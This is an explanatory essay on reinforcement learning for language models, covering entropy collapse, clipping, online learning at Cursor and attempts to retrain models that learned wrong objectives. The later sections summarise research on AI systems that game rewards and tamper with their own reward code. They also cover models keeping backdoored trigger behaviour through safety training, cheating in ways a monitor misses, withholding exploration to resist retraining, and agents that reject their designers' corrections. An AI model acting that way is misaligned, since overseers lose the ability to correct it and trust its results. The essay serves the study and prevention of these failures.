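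When none of the sampled answers uses a particular correct method, the update raises the probability of other correct answers. Because probabilities add up to one, the missing method can become less likely even though it never earned a bad reward. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small part of the correct answers. Their remedy gives less weight to questions the model already answers well. With groups of eight sampled answers, it raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

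### Why training narrows the choices

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a single choice it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The entropy of the model's choice of next token is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.008 when one of them has a probability of 99.9%, and zero when the choice is certain. Researchers use the term *entropy collapse* for a fall in entropy so large that the model stops exploring.

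Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive how a small policy-gradient update changes entropy. With some simplifying assumptions,

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a)\,A(a)\,L(a)\right]$$

where the average is over the policy's own choices, $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$, and $L(a)$ is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens with high advantages are also the ones the model already favours.

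Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the more likely token is correct and training raises its probability to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33. If the other token is correct and training raises its probability to 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. Pretrained models already favour correct answers to many questions, so rewarding correctness mostly lowers entropy. Some of this is desirable, since a model that knows the answer should give it, but it becomes a problem when the model also drops alternatives that it would need later.

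GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers, which strengthens the effect. A simpler method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Petrenko and colleagues made only one update per batch with RLOO, and their models generally lost less entropy than with GRPO.

### From mathematics to tool use and back

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 563 competition mathematics problems and on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model writes code to operate apps. Over a whole run, GRPO reduced the model's entropy by nearly 90%. The table shows results from training on each set separately, averaged over three runs. The results come from the best saved copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, in each run, which can be from well before the run ended.

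| Method | Score on harder AppWorld tasks | Entropy change, AppWorld | Score on AIME 2024 mathematics | Entropy change, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21% | −64% | 45% | −47% |
| DAPO | 28% | +40% | 43% | +158% |
| REPO-R | 25% | −9% | 45% | +91% |
| RLOO | 32% | +4% | 47% | −29% |

REPO-R is Petrenko and colleagues' own version of GRPO, which gives more credit to correct answers that the model considered unlikely.

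In the sequential experiment, the best checkpoints from GRPO, DAPO and REPO-R on one task were trained further on the other, in both directions, with three runs each. The models trained with GRPO did markedly worse in the second stage. Those trained with DAPO, and especially with REPO-R, began the second stage with plenty of entropy and kept exploring throughout.

When training moved from mathematics to AppWorld, part of this gap may be unrelated to the first stage, because GRPO was also the weakest of the three on AppWorld alone. The reverse order is better evidence that the first stage did lasting damage, because GRPO did about as well as the other two on mathematics alone but poorly on it after AppWorld. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the damage to lost exploration, but lost plasticity could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two.

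The second stage was a new task, in which no answer that the first stage had penalised became correct. The experiment shows that a narrowed model learns new things less well, but it does not measure how long such a model takes to return to something it learned to avoid. Reversed rewards would probably be harder to learn, because the first stage would have lowered the probability of the answers that the second stage needed.

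Entropy doesn't always stay low after the first stage. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained a smaller model on easy problems and then on harder ones, using a method designed to preserve entropy. Entropy fell quickly on the easy problems and rose again on the hard ones, and performance dipped only briefly after the switch.

The result also depends on the starting model. When Petrenko and colleagues repeated the AppWorld training with an older model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the pattern reversed. Entropy fell rapidly with RLOO but not with GRPO or a closely related algorithm. Before training, the older model solved nearly 40% of the ordinary test tasks, compared with under 10% for the Qwen 3 models.

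### A limit that holds back rare answers

GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how much one batch can change a token's probability. It divides the new probability by the old one and stops reinforcing the token once this ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2. A token at 0.9 never reaches this limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. A token at 0.001 can rise only to about 0.0012 in one batch, so it needs about 35 batches to reach 0.5, even if it appears and is rewarded in every one.

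DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This *asymmetric clipping* cuts the 35 batches to about 26 and makes it easier for entropy to rise than to fall, but it doesn't help a token that never appears.

Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the collapse to a rounding error in this ratio. Widely used training software stores log-probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits. The rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but they no longer cancel out once the logarithms are converted back into a ratio. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 and one of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.905, so the average multiplier is slightly above 1. Because the ratio tends to look too large, training stops reinforcing rare good tokens too soon and keeps suppressing bad tokens for too long.

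The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when Petrenko and colleagues kept the log-probabilities at full precision and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They suggest that some of the collapses in earlier research came from numerical precision rather than the learning algorithms. Anyone comparing how well two methods explore would therefore need to check the software's numerical precision first.

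### Keeping entropy within bounds

Asymmetric clipping can also raise entropy too much. On mathematics with Qwen-3-32B, DAPO's entropy rose by 519%, and it scored 31% on the 2025 test, compared with 36% for GRPO. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, found that a higher limit prevented collapse but caused an early jump in entropy. After step 100, entropy stayed high but performance levelled off, so high entropy had not kept the model exploring usefully. None of the upper limits they tried, from 1.20 to 1.28, removed the plateau. The most varied tokens also changed during training, from words such as "wait" and "perhaps" to formulaic ones such as "so" and "let".

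The proposed alternative changes what the model's answers are compared with. Training uses only the successes on questions the model usually fails and only the failures on questions it usually gets right, so about 80% of answers have no effect. This kept entropy steady and improved accuracy, but a group of answers with no successes still provides no training signal.

Developers can also reward entropy directly with an *entropy bonus*. A bonus of fixed size can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another, and calculating it exactly takes a lot of memory because the calculation covers every token in the model's vocabulary. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in training on mathematics alone, entropy still fell with a bonus, while a higher clipping limit kept entropy up.

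REPO-R measures entropy in the first batch and doubles its correction whenever entropy falls below that level. When entropy rises above that level, REPO-R halves the correction and eventually reverses it. ADAPO, another of Petrenko and colleagues' methods, adjusts the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in the same way. On AppWorld with the 32-billion-parameter model, ADAPO solved 58% of the harder tasks, compared with 52% for DAPO and 46% for GRPO.

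Keeping average entropy steady doesn't guarantee that a model will keep trying any particular answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.000014 nats to the entropy of a choice. A model could divide its choices evenly between two familiar strategies, with a reasonable entropy of 0.69 nats, and still never try a third that has become better than both. Designers who expect the reward for a particular answer to change would have to track that answer's probability.

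### Staying near an earlier model

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this version. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

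so an answer that the reference model sometimes gives never disappears completely.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, A earns 1 more than B, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2. The best policy still gives B a probability of about 0.67%, so B appears in about a tenth of groups of 16 samples. If the rewards swap, the model soon gets evidence of it. But the penalty also limits improvement. If the reference model gives the better answer a probability of only 0.1%, the best policy gives it 13%.

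Petrenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found the penalty limits learning, and DAPO leaves it out. *Magistral* also reports that the penalty mostly hindered training. Its developers tried using a moving average of the model's own weights as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit.

Another option is to reset the reference to the current model from time to time. This lets learning continue, but it also removes the protection for B. After one reset, the reference gives B a probability of 0.67%, and if A stays the better answer, training lowers the model's probability of B further. After two resets, that probability approaches one in three million. The penalty can even start to preserve the old habit of choosing A. If the rewards swap just after the first reset, the best policy under the penalty gives B only 50%, compared with 99.3% under the original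 reference.

Tai and colleagues used a program that detects when entropy falls sharply while the reward stays flat. It then restores a copy of the model from before the collapse, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. After they returned to the checkpoint at step 20, entropy eventually recovered and the model did better on validation questions than in the original run. This was a single run with several changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also had to repeat steps that took nearly half an hour each.

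Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can restore an answer that the model no longer writes, without waiting for the model to produce it by chance. But rolling back would only make the model stop avoiding an option whose reward has changed if the checkpoint came from before it learned to avoid that option, and the model would lose whatever else it had learned since. Tai and colleagues' trigger might not detect the problem, because a model that stopped trying an option long ago can have steady entropy and a steady reward while that option improves.

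### Learning from users every few hours

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives rewards. They give two examples. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that learns from the matches it makes between drivers and riders, which raised revenue by more than $30 million a year. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, learns from its users in cycles of one and a half to two hours.

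Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same, and the reduction fell almost entirely on rejected ones.

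If a suggestion the model still shows becomes worse, users reject it and the model learns from the rejections within hours. But suppose users accept some kind of suggestion only 15% of the time. Its average reward is −0.10, so the model rightly stops showing it. Later, a change in a popular code library makes the same suggestion useful, and users would accept it 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35. Showing nothing still earns 0, as before, so the model's rewards give it no evidence of the improvement.

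The tool's scale may help. It handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in each two-hour cycle. If this kind of suggestion would fit one request in 10,000, the model has about 3,300 chances per cycle to show it. If the model still shows it 0.1% of the time, about three users see it per cycle. If the rate is one in a million, one user sees it about every 25 days. Feedback on similar suggestions could also change its probability, because they share the network's weights. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much randomness the released model keeps.

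Cursor had a related problem with Composer, its coding agent, which the company can update every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing began to fall sharply. Staff noticed because they monitored that rate separately from the reward, and they changed the reward while the model was still making edits it could learn from.

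For Cursor Tab, a similar check could compare the suggestions it withholds with what users then type. This would resemble the full feedback in the bee game, where players saw what they had missed, but it might overlook good suggestions that users would accept but never type themselves. Cursor could also show a small share of the withheld suggestions. In the example, each one shown would reduce the reward by 0.10 on average while users still rejected most of them. A bad suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment, so forced exploration is much easier to justify here than for a patient in a clinical trial or a robot at the top of a staircase.

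## Retraining a language model that has learned the wrong objective

Cursor's staff corrected Composer's reward while the model was still making edits it could learn from. Developers often discover a fault in the reward later, after the model has learned to exploit it. Such exploitation is called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, and means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. In work published in 2024 and 2025, three teams corrected the reward and retrained their models, but some of the misbehaviour survived each time.

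### Three attempts at correction

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a curriculum of tasks whose rewards it could exploit. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with users' opinions. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, and the model sometimes edited that code. They then retrained the model not to game the earlier tasks, which made it tamper with its reward less often but did not eliminate the tampering.

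*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the last task was only a test and the model never trained on it. The corrected reward therefore never penalized the model for tampering with the code, and any improvement must have come from training on the earlier tasks.

McKee-Reid and colleagues rebuilt the curriculum with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. At each stage the model attempted a task many times, and they trained it on the attempts that scored well. None of their three runs led to tampering, and two ended early because the gaming did not carry over to the later tasks. When they instead generated the training data by letting the model see its reward, reflect and try again, up to five times in one conversation, two of three runs produced some tampering, though very rarely. Even without training, reflection led the model to falsify the checklist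 in 2% of conversations, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts.

Limited exploration had therefore kept the model from discovering a bad behaviour. Reflection might also help a model rediscover a good behaviour it no longer tries, but McKee-Reid and colleagues tested its effect only on gaming. Later models game their tasks without a special curriculum. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models.

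In *Sleeper Agents*, also from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave badly when the prompt contained a particular trigger and well otherwise. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exploration Hacking* that the reinforcement learning ran without the trigger and largely failed. A model that never sees its trigger already behaves well and earns a good reward, so training has nothing to correct.

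*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how adversarial training penalised some bad behaviour, but the models learned to hide it better and kept responding to the trigger. The article calls the experiment a lower bound on how hard it is to remove deception that arises by accident. That seems too strong, because accidental misbehaviour might be less firmly learned than behaviour trained in deliberately. But the basic result has held up. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), reinforcement learning on 200 tasks without a trigger raised a model's success rate by about ten percentage points and left its triggered behaviour effectively unchanged.

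In the third experiment, reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, without a planted trigger, and then misbehaved in other ways too. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. The team then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic tasks, in which the model works through a job using tools.

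### Missing prompts and missing answers

Apart from effects that spread from one prompt to another, the policy-gradient update for answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is proportional to both $d(s)$, the share of training prompts that are $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the model gives that answer. A corrected reward therefore has almost no effect if the prompt almost never appears in training or the model almost never gives the answer.

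With a sleeper agent, $d(s)$ is zero for prompts that contain the trigger. The model would misbehave if it saw one, and the corrected reward would penalise it, but the developers choose the prompts and have left these out. The same is true of the tampering task and, to a large extent, of the agentic tasks. A higher exploration rate would not have helped, because the model wasn't avoiding these situations.

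When a model has abandoned a good answer, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is close to zero instead, so developers can show it the right prompt thousands of times without seeing that answer, as in the example with answers A and B. The model is then like the dog that keeps jumping. None of the three retraining experiments tested whether an abandoned good behaviour returned, only whether bad behaviour remained.

Both problems can occur together. Suppose developers find the trigger and include it in the training prompts. If the model misbehaves on half of its answers to those prompts, nearly every group of 16 contains both good and bad answers, and GRPO can correct the model quickly. If it misbehaves on 99.9% of them, good answers are as rare as B was, so training still seldom samples one.

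### How far a correction spreads

The absence of some prompts from retraining can't fully explain these results, because retraining often changes behaviour on prompts it didn't include. For example, Denison and colleagues' retraining made tampering rarer without penalising it. An alternative explanation is *narrow generalisation*, in which the correction spreads only to prompts that resemble those used in retraining.

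Dubiński and colleagues tested how widely a correction applies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and the harmful answers almost disappeared in the standard test of eight open questions. But when the model was told to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code it was first fine-tuned on, 0.41% of its answers were harmful. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, while GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no harmful answers.

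The remaining 0.41% is only about ten harmful answers, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times. Rare misbehaviour is also slow to train away, even with the right prompts. At that rate, about 6% of groups of 16 answers would contain a harmful one, and the other 94% would give GRPO no training signal about it.

Mixing the two kinds of data produced a much larger gap. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and 10% were ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were harmful, compared with 25.0% when the instruction asked for a Python string. The model saw both in the same stage, so the gap can't come from later training covering up earlier training. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its habits in particular contexts, and that benign data mostly corrects the general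 tendencies.

Narrow generalisation and missing prompts are largely compatible explanations, since the choice of prompts matters more when corrections spread less. They lead to different predictions about wider retraining. If missing prompts are the main problem, adding them should help. MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training reduced the remaining misbehaviour supports this. But developers have to know which prompts to add. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a mix of poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing. A developer who hadn't seen the recipes would be unlikely to test questions that mention fishing.

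The corrected reward may still be wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers collected examples of how a language model had exploited it and used them to train a new reward model. A language model trained with the new reward model scored higher and higher on it, but its results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, and most of its exploits were new.

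In such a case, the bad behaviour occurs in training and earns a high reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace this to compressing many human aims into one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. More exploration wouldn't correct that error and might help the model find it sooner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that standard exploration fixes may not be enough when the reward is faulty.

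### Does a trained agent want reward?

What an agent has learned to pursue partly determines whether a new reward can change its behaviour before it has experienced that reward. In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that people too readily assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for taking out the rubbish. If the robot never pressed the button itself during training, the reward never reinforced pressing it, so the robot may learn to want the rubbish gone and have no interest in the button.

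Incomplete exploration matters to this argument because an agent that tried everything would eventually press the button, receive the reward and learn to press it again. Real agents don't try everything, and some experiments, such as dropping an anvil on themselves, would end their learning. An agent can therefore finish training with a goal that usually coincided with reward, like the CoinRun agent's goal of running to the right.

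Critics replied that training will still favour agents that pursue reward. Whenever the actions that finish the task differ from those that earn the most reward, an agent that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more, so training should gradually select for that way of choosing. On this view, limited exploration preserves the task goal only if these actions never differ during training, which is a hard condition to meet.

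Others defended the argument. They said reward and task completion may coincide early in training, so the agent could come to want either or both. If it later becomes capable enough to foresee how training will change it, it could avoid experiences that would give it new goals, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Some readers thought the claim too broad, because reinforcement learning covers very different agents. An agent that plans with a model and learns as it acts might behave this way, while one that updates only after each episode would not. Researchers who had written earlier about learned objectives said they had already made the central point.

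The experiments do not settle the dispute. Denison and colleagues' model edited its reward code without having trained on that task, which is some evidence for the critics. But it might have learned a general habit of gaming instructions rather than a goal of getting reward. The maze results support Turner, since the agents kept pursuing features of their first goal after the second had replaced it.

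How designers can correct an agent depends on whether it wants reward itself or something else, such as the rubbish being gone. An agent that wanted reward could change its behaviour as soon as someone told it that its designers had changed the rule and it understood this, as a model-based agent does when it replans. But it would also have a reason to tamper with the reward. An agent that wanted the rubbish gone would not have that reason, but telling it about a different reward would not by itself change what it did. Its designers would have to train the new behaviour, and would face the problems of missing experience.

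### An agent that judges its own updates

Some researchers deliberately build agents that protect their current values. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe one in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The agent first learns a reward model and value estimates from data that contain no reward hacking. When a later reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set threshold, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it.

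The agent then scores the behaviour of both copies with its present estimates. Over $n$ steps, the score of a run is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $\hat R$ is the current reward model and $Q$ the current value estimate. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode.

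In Rocks and Diamonds, one of the test tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. A switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. An ordinary agent learns to use the switch and collect rocks. The cautious agent predicts that training on the new reward would make it collect rocks, which it still scores at −1 each, so it rejects the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, cautious agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

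The same rule would probably reject a genuine correction. Suppose the designers decide that rocks really are worth 10. The agent receives the same number as it did from the faulty switch and can't use its own estimates to tell the two apart, so it would still score the rocks at −1 and reject the evidence. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the agent never rejects an experience that would improve its true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in its scores. But after a real change from −1 to 10, each rock's score is off by 11, so even over a single step with a single rock, the guarantee covers only improvements larger than 22.

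This design could also block corrections that ordinary agents make easily. In the safe-and-risky example, an ordinary agent learns within six steps that the safe action's reward has fallen to −20. The cautious agent would forecast that learning this would lead it to take the risky action. Because it still values the risky action at about −9 and the safe action at 1, it would discard this evidence.

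The rule does not block every new reward. In one version of another task, the agent accepted a new bonus of 5 that did not interfere with what it already valued. Rewards that differ from the prediction by less than the threshold are also accepted without a check, so designers might introduce a correction in small steps, though a gradual corruption could enter the same way. Designers could also correct the reward model directly instead of sending the new reward through the agent's experience, much as they could replace the −10 in Dyna's table. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated starting estimates "can entrench bad preferences". In five of their seven tasks, freezing the reward model after its first training worked as well as training on the true reward, which makes clearer how much the method depends on that first model being right.

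### Penalising cheating and cutting it out

A penalty on cheating gives a model new evidence only about the cheating that someone detects. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returned both a solution and the code that tested it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or solving an easier problem.

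Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated by replacing the test in 2.0% of attempts and by removing the rule in 1.6%. Ward and colleagues used a monitor that detected only the first kind of cheating, and penalised the model when it was detected. The model stopped replacing the test, but exploration led it to remove the rule, which wasn't penalised, in about 26% of attempts. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same effect. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

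*Gradient routing* instead uses the monitor to decide which neurons each attempt updates. Ward and colleagues added two sets of extra neurons to the model. Attempts without detected cheating updated both sets, while attempts with detected cheating updated only the second. Detected cheating still earned its full reward, so the model had no incentive to switch to an undetected kind. While the second set was turned off, the model also trained on separate coding problems where it could not cheat. After training, the researchers deleted the second set.

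Cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing was essential, because the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts when the researchers deleted the second set without having routed the updates.

Unlike retraining, deleting neurons can weaken the bad behaviour without anyone having to bring it out again. But the developers must set up the neurons and the monitor before the faulty training begins. If they discover the fault only after ordinary training, they have no separate part to delete. Deletion also can't recover a good answer that the model has stopped giving, unless the cheating had replaced it.

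### Repairing the reward and starting again

Developers can instead correct the reward and train a new policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's original reward and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the method finds a policy that does well under the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a separate *reference policy*, such as an older system or a set of simple rules. Their preferences train $g$, and the next round uses the repaired reward. In a traffic task, for example, a reward for average speed can lead cars to block a motorway's entrance ramps, and people can spot this fault by comparing the cars' behaviour with ordinary driving.

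The reference policy can do things the faulty policy has learned to avoid, so it provides evidence that the faulty policy would not. It doesn't need to be very good, as long as it differs from the faulty policy in ways that people can judge. On tests designed to provoke reward hacking, this approach needed far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward function from preferences.

The method is better suited to correcting rewards that are too generous than penalties that are too strict. When the original reward ranked two runs in the opposite order to people's preference, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. That works well for the blocked ramps, but if the original reward wrongly penalised something useful, the better run's reward needs raising. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce this tendency over successive rounds, so it may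 delay that correction but shouldn't prevent it.

A policy trained from scratch has not learned any habits from the old reward, including avoiding things that only the old reward penalised. It may still exploit any remaining faults in the new reward, as the experiment with the retrained reward model showed. For a large language model, starting again usually means rolling back to a checkpoint from before the faulty training.

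### Showing the model what to do

A demonstration supplies an answer whether or not the model would have given it. If a single prompt has a few possible answers, and training shows the model answer $a$, the ordinary update for imitation raises that answer's score by

$$\Delta\theta(a) = \eta\,[1-\pi(a)]$$

which is largest when the answer is rare. In reinforcement learning, the expected update is smallest then. For answer B after the swap, with its probability of 0.001, reinforcement learning raises the score by about $0.001\,\eta$ per update on average, while a demonstration raises it by about $\eta$, a thousand times as much. At a probability of one in a million, a demonstration has a million times the effect.

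Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared two ways of handling bad training examples: deleting them and replacing them with correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. Deleting half of the bad advice before training lowered the rate only to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. In a model trained on examples of reward hacking, deleting a quarter of them did not change how much it cheated, but replacing that quarter with honest solutions reduced its cheating score from about 63 to 42. The original model scored 21.

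Epifano also tried to repair the misaligned medical models by training them for 107 more steps on one of three sets of examples.

| Further training | Harmful answers | Quality of medical answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% | 75.0 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |

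The corrections worked almost equally well on new medical questions, so developers may not need to find the exact prompts that caused the harm. Training on ordinary chat, which corrected no medical advice, also halved the rate of harmful answers. These figures are averages over three training runs. None of the repairs fully restored the original model's medical quality score of 85.5. Epifano did not test whether cues from the bad data could still trigger harmful answers, as they did in Dubiński and colleagues' models after those models had passed the standard test.

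Demonstrations may help even when a model's behaviour obstructs retraining. Jang and colleagues found that researchers can make models withhold exploration and so resist reinforcement learning. In their experiments, fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the suppressed ability. Li and Shi's model likewise began requesting access to protected files after a single demonstration, although every method that relied on reward alone had failed.

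A demonstration of good behavior can correct a model only if it is paired with the right prompt, or one similar enough for the effect to generalize. Hubinger and colleagues' safety training included fine-tuning on good answers, and the models still misbehaved when given their trigger. Psychologists who use response prevention know which situation the patient avoids and can arrange it, but developers may first have to find the situation that causes the bad behavior. If the model behaves well everywhere they have looked, they have little indication of where to search next.
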